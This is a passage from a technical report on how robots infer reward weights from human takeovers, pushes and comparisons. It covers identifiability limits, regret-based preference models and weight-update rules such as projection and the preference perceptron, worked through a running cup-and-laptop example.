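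| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses a needed stop with 99% probability at each step | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops about 99% of successful runs | 59% | 61% |

RIFT worked well despite misleading silence because it averages penalties. If the supervisor misses 99% of needed stops, the average penalty for a bad action falls from 1 to 0.01, but it is still higher than the penalty for a good one. A learner that treated each silence as a strict inequality would lack this protection. The misses in this test were random, though, and a person who never looks at one part of the task would produce no penalty there. False stops do more damage than missed ones because they end the run, so the learner gets no data on what would have followed.

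How the learner represents a stop also matters. When the researchers treated it as the end of the task, the policy learned to avoid stops even with the penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. An early end forfeits all later reward, and that loss outweighed everything else. They therefore recorded the stop as a break in the data, after which the task could in principle have continued. (Whether a robot has an incentive to let people stop it is a separate question.)

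RIFT learns a policy rather than inferring reward weights. It chooses among the policies that avoid stops by staying close to the initial policy, so it depends on that policy containing useful information about the task. When the initial policy had been trained only to avoid stops, RIFT barely changed its success rate of nearly 50%. The paper also proves that if the face contains at least two different policies, no rule for choosing among them can work for every task, because a reward for an action that another policy takes more often would make the chosen one suboptimal. All of the supervisors were simulated, so the results are better evidence for the geometry than for performance with real people.

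### Spreading one takeover over several steps

A takeover happens at one moment, but the mistake usually began earlier and would have continued. Several methods therefore spread the takeover's effect over neighbouring steps.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends what is inferred from an intervention to predicted future situations. The system shows the person where the robot will go over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its current action. If the person takes over, the method assumes that they would also prefer their own action to the robot's in each of the next L predicted situations, so one intervention provides several comparisons.

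The assumption is less likely to hold as L grows. For example, a driver who steers left to avoid a car would not keep steering left once past it. Cai and colleagues derive a bound on how far the robot's performance can fall short of the person's. A larger L reduces one part of the bound by covering more of the situations the robot will meet, but increases another part because more of the comparisons are wrong. In a driving simulator, results improved as L rose from 2 to 4 steps (less than half a second) and got worse with longer horizons.

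Five university students took part in the tests with people. After 10,000 steps of simulated driving, which took about 12 minutes, the method's policy succeeded in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method and 95% for a person driving. The students controlled the car for 2,900 of the steps with this method and 4,900 with the competing one. In a separate test with a computer policy as the supervisor, success fell from 81% to 42% when the researchers removed the comparisons and kept only imitation of the supervisor's actions.

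Showing people the predicted path should also make their silence more informative, because they can see what they are allowing. The method does not use this information, since it records comparisons only when someone takes over. It learns a policy directly, without modeling the reward.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, lowers the reward for the steps just before an intervention. It starts with a policy learned from 20 demonstrations and trains a second policy that adds small adjustments to the first one's actions. The designers supply the reward, which is 10 for success and −2 for failure. When a person intervenes, the method subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the robot's last step, 0.03 from the step before and 0.018 from the one before that. The penalties shrink because an earlier step is less likely to have caused the intervention. They apply only to the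 first two interventions in a run, so they total at most 0.196, or about 2% of the reward for success.

On an easy peg-in-hole task, the full method reached 100% success after 8 minutes of training. Without the penalties, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Without direct training on the human's actions, it reached only 20%. Using the timing of interventions therefore helped, but using the person's actions helped much more. This comparison covers only one task. Across all five real-robot tasks, the full method's final success rates ranged from 88% to 100%.

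The three penalised steps cover less than half a second, since the robot takes seven actions per second. If people wait for progress to stall before intervening, the cause may come before those steps. *Res-HIL* uses the interventions to adjust a known reward for training a policy, not to infer reward weights. The penalty of 0.05 was chosen to avoid overwhelming the reward for success, so it is not an estimate of how much the person disliked the robot's behaviour.

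Q-OIL, a method from Teegavarapu and colleagues, adds a bonus to the steps in which the human is in control. Reinforcement learning normally passes credit back to earlier steps, which here would reward the failures that led to the takeover. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value, one with the bonus and one without, and passing back only the second. On a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL completed the task in 50% of trials, while a method without the bonus never did. Q-OIL also needs its designers to supply a reward for success, and it learns a policy rather than the weights behind people's decisions to intervene.

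## Ambiguity that more corrections cannot remove

The three corrections in the cup example left a wide range of possible clearance weights. More corrections from different angles would narrow that range, but other ambiguities remain however many corrections people make. Weights are identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine them. They are partly identifiable if unlimited data would determine them only up to some transformation, such as a change of scale.

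### Scale and the person's reliability

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no comparison between plans, so error-free corrections can narrow the cone of possible weights to a single ray but cannot pick out a point on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, regard this ambiguity as harmless. Scale matters only if the robot must compare reward with something else, such as the burden of intervening.

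People's mistakes can reveal more than their error-free choices. Under the probabilistic choice formula, the odds of picking the better of two plans are exp(β × reward gap). Suppose a person picks the better plan 75% of the time in one comparison and 90% of the time in another. The odds are 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, so β times the gap is about 1.1 in the first comparison and 2.2 in the second, which means the second gap is twice the first. If the person never made mistakes, they would pick the better plan every time in both comparisons, and the learner could not tell which gap was larger.

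But the gaps could be 1.1 and 2.2 with β = 1, or 0.11 and 0.22 with β = 10. Choices depend only on the product of β and the weights, so the learner can infer the scale of the weights from mistakes only if β is already known. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning a task whose rewards are already known.

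### Features that corrections cannot separate

Suppose a phone is lying against the laptop, and the robot scores the cup's distance from each. Every push that moves the cup away from the laptop moves it the same distance away from the phone. Three pushes might give the feature differences (0.6, 0.6), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.1). These form a matrix with one row per correction and one column per feature. The matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions its rows cover, is 1 because every row is a multiple of (1, 1), but the robot has two weights to learn.

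If the weights are θ₁ for the laptop and θ₂ for the phone, the largest push changes the reward by 0.6 × (θ₁ + θ₂). The reward changes from the other pushes also depend only on this sum, so none of the pushes gives evidence about how the sum is divided between the two objects.

| Weights (laptop, phone) | Gain from (0.6, 0.6) | Gain from (0.4, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.15 |
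| (0, 1) | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| (3, −2) | 0.6 | 1.4 |

A thousand more pushes past the same two objects would not rule out any of the four settings. The last column shows a push after someone moves the phone to the far side of the desk, so that the cup moves away from the laptop and slightly towards the phone. This push raises the rank to 2. If the person never makes mistakes, the push rules out only (0, 1), and the robot needs corrections from many more angles to narrow the ratio of the weights. If the person makes mistakes at a known β, repeated choices reveal the size of each gain, and two independent rows are enough to solve for both weights.

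*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves that, for noisy choices, two lists of weights produce the same choice probabilities exactly when the difference between them is at right angles to every feature difference. The n weights are therefore identifiable if and only if the matrix of feature differences has rank n. A feature that never varies gives this matrix a column of zeros, so its weight can't be identified. For example, if a holder keeps the cup upright whatever the arm does, any weight on uprightness fits. In the paper's model, people compare only the features that stand out in a particular pair, so a weight can also be unidentifiable because nobody notices its feature.

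The conditions become stricter if each choice reflects several objectives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives an identifiability condition that requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences for k features, or six for three features. Even then, comparisons cannot identify the individual objectives. The learner cannot tell which is which when there are two, and infinitely many rotations of the objectives fit the same choices when there are three or more.

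### What each kind of data can determine

The same questions arise when the reward is not a weighted sum of features. A more general reward function assigns a number to each step based on the situation, the action and the next situation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for comparing kinds of data in this setting.

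"Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning" treats a data source as a function f that takes the true reward R and returns everything the learner would observe with unlimited data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The changes to R that leave f(R) the same are the source's invariances. The robot then uses the learned reward to compute something else, g(R), such as the best policy. The ambiguity does no harm if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. For example, multiplying R by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy, so a robot that only needs that policy doesn't need to know the scale of R.

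Potential shaping is a less obvious invariance. It gives each situation s a number q(s), called a potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γq(s′) − q(s),

where γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Without discounting, this is like paying a robot 2 for each metre it lifts the cup and charging it 2 for each metre it lowers it. Every path from the desk to the same shelf earns the same extra amount, so the ranking of paths stays the same. If "net height gained" were one of the robot's features, it would have a feature difference of zero in every correction between such paths. In a weighted sum, potential shaping therefore appears as a missing direction in the matrix.

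Another invariance arises when an action's outcome is random. Suppose a cup placed on a narrow shelf stays up nine times in ten. A reward of 1 if it stays and −9 if it falls averages zero, as does a reward of −1 if it stays and 9 if it falls. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution because it moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. This ambiguity cannot arise if the reward depends only on the situation and the action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats that simpler case and concludes that expert behaviour determines the reward up to a potential.

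The table gives Skalse and colleagues' main results. "Noisy" means that people choose by a formula like the one above, with a β that is given to the learner.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
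| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping, redistribution between outcomes, rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting points, rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of path fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of path fragments | Scale, rewards for impossible steps and, in some environments, other changes that preserve order | Not always |

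The framework does not cover corrections separately. If we treat a correction as a comparison between two whole plans, it can tell us at most what comparisons of whole paths can, because people can compare the robot's plan only with plans they can produce. The "yes" for noisy comparisons also depends on what people see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states the guarantee for people who observe everything that happens along both paths.

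Two sources with different invariances leave less ambiguity together than either does alone. But Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so data from several environments may help more. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a test for two experts who share a reward function. The test uses a system of equations linking the experts' behaviour, with two unknowns for each situation. If the rank of the system is one less than the number of unknowns (19 for ten situations), the experts' behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant.

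The learner can also try to infer only part of the reward. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), one player's choices determine which environments another player faces, and the first player tries to learn only the parts of the second player's reward that matter strategically.

It is hard to judge from the weights alone how much a remaining error matters. Rescaled weights, for example, can be far from the originals but lead to identical behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) develops a family of distances that remove the effects of shaping, redistribution and scale before comparing two rewards. Regret is the reward lost by acting on the wrong reward function, and worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small.

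They also show that noisy demonstrations determine how all policies rank in the same environment, while optimal demonstrations usually determine only which policies are best. The full ranking is useful when a robot cannot find or carry out the best policy and has to choose another.

### When summed rewards miss the best policy

Most methods for learning from comparisons assume that people prefer the stretch of behaviour with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that even unlimited comparisons made this way can fail to identify the best policy.

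In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action averages 0.5, so it is the better choice. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. But someone who compares outcomes by total reward, without error, ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from those comparisons whether to gamble.

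The failure also occurs with noisy choices if tasks can end at different times. For example, a robot might receive a reward of -1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step turns this penalty into a bonus of 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. But if people compare only stretches of equal length, the addition raises both totals equally and does not change their choices. In Knox and colleagues' experiments on tasks of this type, the standard method performed catastrophically unless they added a workaround. Similarly, if people's pushes only bend a robot arm's path and the number of steps is fixed, the reward or penalty for an extra step cannot be inferred from those pushes.

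A third failure involves the discount rate. Suppose one action earns 1 now, and another earns nothing now but leads to 2 on the next step. The delayed reward is better if γ is above 0.5 and worse if it is below. Comparisons of single steps show only immediate rewards, so they cannot determine which action is best unless the learner knows γ. (Comparisons of single outputs from a language model have the same form.)

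These results are compatible with the more favourable table above because the assumptions differ. Skalse and colleagues assume the discount rate is known, and their comparisons include fragments of different lengths, which would reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Their table also lists error-free comparisons of fragments as insufficient in some environments, as they are in the gamble.

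Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a stretch by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. When the prize is 11, such a person prefers the gamble even if it loses, because gambling was the right decision. When the prize is 9, they prefer the safe action even to a winning gamble. Stretches with zero regret always rank highest, and together they show which actions are optimal in every situation. Unlimited comparisons therefore identify the best policies, with or without noise.

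The proof works only if people recognise good decisions and can ignore luck. Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from online workers who watched a delivery vehicle move around a grid. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better than the summed-reward model and led to better policies. But the delivery task involved no chance, so the experiment did not test whether people would prefer a sound gamble that lost.

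### Values and planning errors

Every guarantee so far assumes that the learner has the right model of the person. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a completely correct model outside very narrow tasks. Their 2024 work derives exact conditions on how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

A correct model may not be enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, they value the whole sequence at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy. At the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they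 go home without using the membership. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount this way generally does not contain enough information to identify the best policy. Discounting matters less for a push that improves the robot's motion within seconds than for advice about exercise.

Armstrong and Mindermann make a more general argument, in which the learner does not know how the person's values lead to action:

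1. A person's behaviour depends on a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever process turns values into actions, including every bias and mistake. The learner can observe neither directly.
2. Give the learner perfect data, so that it knows what the person would do in every situation.
3. For every reward function, at least one planner produces exactly this behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed actions will do.
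4. The observations therefore rule out no reward function. Whatever policy the robot follows, under some reward function its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.
5. More observations cannot help, because the learner already predicts the person perfectly.

Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest explanation, does not remove this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward, and by this measure several absurd explanations are among the simplest. The person may want nothing and act by reflex. They may value each action they take for its own sake and choose perfectly, or hate each action they take and always choose the worst one. A short program can build any of these explanations from the shortest description of the behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description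 because it has to reproduce the behaviour.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't rule out the opposite of a sensible one. If we flip the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given, behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. In the choice formula, this means changing the signs of both β and the weights. A person with weights of (1, 0.6, 0.5) and β = 10 pushes the arm exactly like one with weights of (−1, −0.6, −0.5) and β = −10, even though the second person wants a slow, tilted cup close to the laptop and reliably pushes against those preferences.

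The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the proofs assume a "reasonable" language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The claim that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a full account of human error would have to specify the size of every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. But the problem of the reversed explanation does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot determine what someone wants.

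### How much the learner has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer what a person wants.

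The methods described earlier in this report already make several such assumptions. Reading a push as θ·ΔΦ > 0 assumes that people push towards what they like better, which excludes the reversed explanation and the explanation that the push was a reflex. Using a short list of features makes it hard to claim that the person values every action for its own sake. These assumptions seem modest in the cup and laptop example, and they are enough to make a push useful evidence.

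Less absurd explanations are harder to exclude. Someone who always pushes the arm very wide of the laptop may care a great deal about it, may misjudge distances, or may have a different belief about the situation, such as that the cup is full. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this last, additional source of ambiguity, which arises because behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world.

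*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for comparisons. People may choose by default, or give different amounts of attention to different pairs. If the learner allows any pattern of defaults, every set of rewards fits the observed choices. If it rules out defaults but allows any pattern of attention, the rewards must still rank each pair the way people usually chose, but the learner cannot infer the size of the difference in reward from how often they chose each option. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind or training a larger model does not help, and a prior can only favour one explanation on grounds other than the data.

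A calibration task could also help here. Researchers can tell people which route the arm should take, as in the user study by Bajcsy and colleagues, then measure how far people overshoot and subtract that error later. They then have to assume that people make the same errors when pursuing their own goals. That assumption is still normative, but it seems easier to defend than a model of human error chosen in advance.

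### New scenes

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories in physics always make the same predictions, evidence never changes their relative probability, and it makes no difference which one people use. A robot can treat two weight settings as interchangeable in this way only as long as both recommend the same plans.

While the phone is lying against the laptop, a robot that puts all its reward weight on avoiding the phone protects the laptop just as well as one that puts it all on avoiding the laptop. Once someone moves the phone across the room, the first robot may carry coffee straight over the laptop. Its weights have not changed, and they still fit every correction it has received.

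Changes in how the world responds to actions can have the same effect. Suppose the robot moves to a narrower shelf, from which cups fall half the time. The reward of 1 for staying and −9 for falling averages −4 there, while the reward of −1 for staying and 9 for falling averages +4. The two rewards were equivalent on the old shelf, but the robot should avoid the new shelf under the first and use it under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learner cannot detect redistribution of reward between outcomes, the learned reward can give almost any average value to an action whose outcome probabilities have changed. Their result assumes that the reward can depend on each step's outcome in any way. Restricting the reward to a short list of features prevents much of this ambiguity, provided the list is right.

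Jeon and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot arm that trades off efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. They consider 1,371 possible weight settings, all with nonnegative weights, and assume error-free feedback. A designer chooses three equal weights that produce the desired paths in two training scenes. Many other settings also produce ideal paths in the training scenes, so more demonstrations of the best path in those scenes could not distinguish between them. But in two test scenes, some of these settings take the arm too close to the person or the table.

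The designer then corrects an inefficient path that stays too close to the table. This rules out weights that would give up a lot of efficiency to stay near it. Finally, the robot shows two more paths, and the designer prefers the one that puts efficiency ahead of distance from the table. Only a small set of weights remains, and all of them produce paths with the same feature totals as the true weights in all four scenes. They still differ from one another, and a fifth scene could distinguish between them.

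## Changing the weights as little as possible

After a push, the robot still needs a single list of weights to plan its next path. But the first push in the cup example leaves half of all directions open, and some may stay open no matter how many pushes follow. A minimal-change update picks the list nearest to the current one from all those that fit the correction.

*Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms* (Crammer, Dekel and colleagues, 2006) builds a family of learning methods on this rule. The basic task is to sort items into two classes, but the mathematics carries over to pairs of plans. The new weights must fit the latest example while staying close to the old ones, so that the learner keeps what it learned before. The methods are called passive-aggressive because they change nothing if the weights already fit the example, and otherwise make whatever change it requires.

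### Moving to the boundary

Write θ′ for the new weights. The task is to minimise ½‖θ′ − θ‖², half the squared straight-line distance from the current weights, subject to θ′·ΔΦ ≥ 0. (With > instead of ≥ there would be no nearest setting, because the robot could always move a little closer to the boundary.) If the current weights already satisfy the condition, they stay as they are. If not:

1. Only movement along ΔΦ changes the value of θ·ΔΦ. Movement at right angles to ΔΦ adds distance and gains nothing, so θ′ = θ + τΔΦ for some positive number τ.
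2. The shortest such move ends on the boundary, where θ′·ΔΦ = 0. Substituting gives θ·ΔΦ + τ‖ΔΦ‖² = 0.
3. Therefore τ = −θ·ΔΦ / ‖ΔΦ‖².

This move is called a projection. In the cup example, θ·ΔΦ = −0.23 and ‖ΔΦ‖² = 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.46, so τ = 0.5 and

θ′ = (1, 0.2, 0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.3, 0.6, −0.1) = (0.85, 0.5, 0.45).

The two later corrections in that example, one to save time and one to level the cup, do not change these weights because the weights already satisfy both conditions. All three corrections together are consistent with a clearance weight between about 0.56 and 2 times the speed weight. The robot ends up at 0.59, near the edge of that range, whereas Jin and colleagues' directional method would move to the centre of the remaining region.

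Stopping early helps because a projection moves the robot's weights closer to every setting that fits the correction, including the true one, whichever that is. The table shows the distance to each of the four explanations of the push.

| Explanation | Weights | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance matters more | (1, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Clearance matters far more | (1, 3, 0.5) | 2.80 | 2.51 |
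| Speed matters less | (0.2, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| The person wants the cup tilted | (1, 0.2, −2) | 2.50 | 2.47 |

Crammer and colleagues base their error bounds on this shrinking distance. The distance may shrink only slightly, though, and it isn't guaranteed to shrink at all if the correction was a mistake.

On the boundary, the robot's old plan and the corrected one score equally. Engineers therefore usually require the corrected plan to score higher by some margin M, which changes the step to τ = (M − θ·ΔΦ)/‖ΔΦ‖². Crammer and colleagues use a margin of 1 and call the choice rather arbitrary. It does little harm in their setting because their weights start at zero, so a larger margin only scales them all up by the same factor. The cup robot starts with meaningful weights, and the margin affects the ratios between them. A margin of 0.1 takes the weights to (0.78, 0.63, 0.43), but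 a margin of 1 takes them to (0.20, 1.80, 0.23), where clearance counts nine times as much as speed. If the true weights are (1, 0.6, 0.5), the update with a margin of 1 takes the robot's weights from a distance of 0.40 to a distance of 1.47.

The update also uses only the latest correction, so it can undo an earlier one. Suppose the robot is at (0.85, 0.5, 0.45) and the person levels the cup but slightly reduces clearance, with ΔΦ = (0, −0.1, +0.1). The projection gives (0.85, 0.475, 0.475), and under these weights the robot again prefers its original path past the laptop. Some weights satisfy both corrections. A robot that stores its corrections can look for the nearest point that fits them all, here about (0.83, 0.50, 0.50), but it must then solve a larger problem after every push.

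### Other measures of a small change

Straight-line distance is only one way to measure how much the weights have changed. The robot could instead minimize the sum of the sizes of the changes. A change of 1 in the clearance weight moves θ·ΔΦ by 0.6, compared with 0.3 for speed and 0.1 for uprightness, so the robot would change only the clearance weight, by 0.23/0.6 ≈ 0.383. Or it could minimize the largest single change. Moving all three weights by the same amount then counts as no more than moving one, so each moves in the direction that helps, by 0.23/(0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.23.

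To see how the behaviour differs, suppose the robot must later choose between two paths with equal clearance, one of which is 0.2 faster but leaves the cup 0.5 less upright.

| What the update keeps small | New weights | Gain from the faster, tilted path |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | (0.85, 0.5, 0.45) | −0.055 |
| Sum of the changes | (1, 0.583, 0.5) | −0.050 |
| Largest change | (0.77, 0.43, 0.27) | +0.019 |

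Only the robot that limited its largest weight change takes the faster path and tips the coffee. With the original weights, the robot would also have rejected that path. The push that led to the new choice was about a laptop, and it lowered uprightness by only 0.1, probably by accident. Limiting the largest change still cut the weight on uprightness nearly in half, because once the other two weights had moved by 0.23, moving the third by as much did not increase the largest change.

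A further option suits weights that are positive and sum to one, so that each is a share of the total. The usual distance between two lists of shares is relative entropy, Σ θ′ᵢ ln(θ′ᵢ/θᵢ), which is zero when the lists are the same and grows as they diverge. Minimising it on the boundary, with the shares still summing to one, gives

θ′ᵢ = θᵢ exp(ηΔΦᵢ) / Z,

where η is just large enough to reach the boundary and Z restores the sum. The update multiplies weights where the projection adds to them. As shares, the cup robot's weights are (0.59, 0.12, 0.29). With η ≈ 1.23, the update multiplies the speed weight by 0.69, the clearance weight by 2.10 and the uprightness weight by 0.88, and after rescaling the shares are (0.45, 0.27, 0.28). Crammer and colleagues credit Littlestone, Warmuth, Kivinen and others with promoting this way of deriving updates, as a compromise between fitting the new example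 and staying close to the old weights.

Multiplication never turns a positive weight negative, so this robot could never learn that the person wants the cup tilted. It also never changes a weight of zero, so if the designer gave a feature no weight at the start, no number of pushes will give it any.

### Requiring the corrected plan to be the best

Operations researchers have studied a stricter version of the same problem for decades. In *Inverse Optimization*, Ahuja and Orlin (2001) start with a list of costs and a desired solution, and look for the smallest change in the costs that makes the solution optimal. They measure the change by either the sum of the weighted changes to each cost or the largest of them. If the original problem is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear, the inverse problem is also a linear program under either measure, so standard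 software can solve it. According to *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025), the usual aim is still to change the given objective as little as possible.

The desired solution has to beat every alternative, where a correction in the robot example only has to beat the robot's own plan. Suppose the arm could also take a compromise path, which differs from its original plan by (−0.1, +0.3, 0). Under the projected weights (0.85, 0.5, 0.45), the compromise is better than the path the person pushed the arm onto. Inverse optimisation rules those weights out, because the pushed path must also win against the compromise, which requires

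3 × clearance weight ≥ 2 × speed weight + uprightness weight.

The nearest weights that satisfy this are about (0.73, 0.61, 0.36). The same push now gives a clearance weight 0.83 times the speed weight, up from 0.59.

That reads too much into a shove. The pushed path is a smooth bump computed from one force, and the person never compared it with the compromise. It may not be optimal under any sensible weights, because the formula that bends the path is not designed to find an optimal one. *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of fit* (2015) shows that the exact version is brittle in linear programs, because no nonzero list of costs can make a solution optimal if it lies even slightly inside the boundary of what is possible. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews a literature that has since expanded to solutions that are only approximately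 optimal.

One variant, the partial inverse problem, looks better suited to a push. Only part of the desired solution is known, and the goal is to find costs under which some optimal solution contains that part. For the robot, these would be weights under which some best path goes through the point where the person put the arm. The engineer would no longer have to guess the rest of the intended path.

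### Steps of a fixed size

Bajcsy's and Losey's robots use an even simpler update, θ′ = θ + αΔΦ, where α is a positive constant. Losey and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule by approximating the likelihood and keeping only the most probable weights. The derivation has four steps:

1. The prior is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the robot's initial weights, θ⁰, with variance α. Its logarithm is −‖θ − θ⁰‖²/(2α), plus a constant.
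2. The likelihood of the corrected plan should compare its reward with that of every plan the person could have wanted, which is too slow to compute during a push. Losey and colleagues approximate the comparison around the robot's own plan. Apart from a term for the person's effort, which does not depend on θ, the logarithm of the likelihood becomes θ·ΔΦ.
3. The most probable weights maximise the sum, θ·ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ⁰‖²/(2α). Setting the slope to zero gives ΔΦ = (θ − θ⁰)/α, so θ = θ⁰ + αΔΦ.
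4. After several independent corrections the feature differences add up, so the robot can add αΔΦ to its latest weights each time.

The approximate likelihood keeps rising as the weights move further along ΔΦ, so only the prior limits how far they move. The step's length therefore depends on α and the size of the feature difference, not on how far the robot is from agreeing with the person.

| Rule | New weights | θ′·ΔΦ |
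|---|---|---|
| Projection | (0.85, 0.5, 0.45) | 0 |
| Fixed step, α = 0.2 | (0.94, 0.32, 0.48) | −0.138 |
| Fixed step, α = 0.5 | (0.85, 0.5, 0.45) | 0 |
| Fixed step, α = 1 | (0.7, 0.8, 0.4) | +0.23 |

At α = 0.5 the fixed step happens to land on the boundary. At α = 1 it ends as far beyond the boundary as it started short of it. At α = 0.2 the robot still prefers its original plan after one push, and it would take three identical pushes in total to change that. If the push were half as large, halving every entry of ΔΦ, the projection would give the same weights as before, while the fixed step would move them half as far. If people push harder when they care more, the fixed step uses that information, but its result also depends on μ, the engineer's setting for how far a given force bends the path.

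The fixed step is also sensitive to the overall scale of the weights. Starting weights of (10, 2, 5) produce exactly the same plans as (1, 0.2, 0.5). A projection takes them to (8.5, 5, 4.5), ten times the earlier answer. A fixed step with α = 0.5 takes them only to (9.85, 2.3, 4.95), so the robot hardly learns anything.

Losey and colleagues tested their approximations by comparing their rule with a full Bayesian calculation in a simple simulated task. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the full calculation and 0.62 for the approximate rule. The difference is small, but they had chosen α so that both methods agreed after the first correction, and the full calculation considered only two possible values of one weight.

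### Low regret with wrong weights

With α = 1 and starting weights of zero, the fixed step is the preference perceptron. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proposed it for search engines and recommendations. In coactive learning, the system proposes something, the person returns something slightly better, and the system updates its weights. The person doesn't have to supply the best answer. For example, someone who rents film B after being offered film A has shown that they prefer B to A, though they might like other films even more.

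Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on regret. Suppose that no plan's list of feature totals is longer than L, and that each correction closes at least a fraction q of the gap between the system's proposal and the best possible one. Then the average regret over T rounds is at most

2L‖θ*‖ / (q√T).

The proof compares two quantities:

1. Each round adds ΔΦ to the weights. The system had picked the best proposal under its own weights, so θ·ΔΦ is zero or negative, and the squared length of θ grows by at most ‖ΔΦ‖², which is no more than 4L². After T rounds, θ is no longer than 2L√T.
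2. The same additions raise θ·θ* by the true value of each improvement. After T rounds, θ·θ* is the sum of all the improvements people made.
3. Since θ·θ* cannot exceed the length of θ times the length of θ*, the improvements add up to at most 2L√T‖θ*‖. Each improvement is at least q times the regret in that round, so dividing by qT gives the bound.

With L = 1, ‖θ*‖ = 1 and q = 0.5, the average regret is at most 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. If some corrections fall short of the promised fraction, the bound increases by their average shortfall divided by q. No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in the worst case, which Shivaswamy and Joachims construct by introducing a new feature in every round.

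The bound requires corrections to be improvements, and Shivaswamy and Joachims tested this with records of 16 undergraduates answering questions with Google. They put every result a student had clicked at the top of the list, then scored the original and rearranged lists using human judgements of relevance. The rearranged list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Clicking is much easier than steering a heavy robot arm, so harmful corrections may be more common with robots.

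Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied the approach to two robots, one doing household chores and one working at a grocery checkout. People could pick a better path from a ranked list on a touch screen, move one point of a path in a simulator, or, on one of the robots, move the weightless arm by hand. A few corrections, taking a few minutes, were enough to train the robots. They also state that their scoring function converges in theory to the user's hidden one, but a regret bound does not establish that, because regret measures only the reward lost on the tasks that came up.

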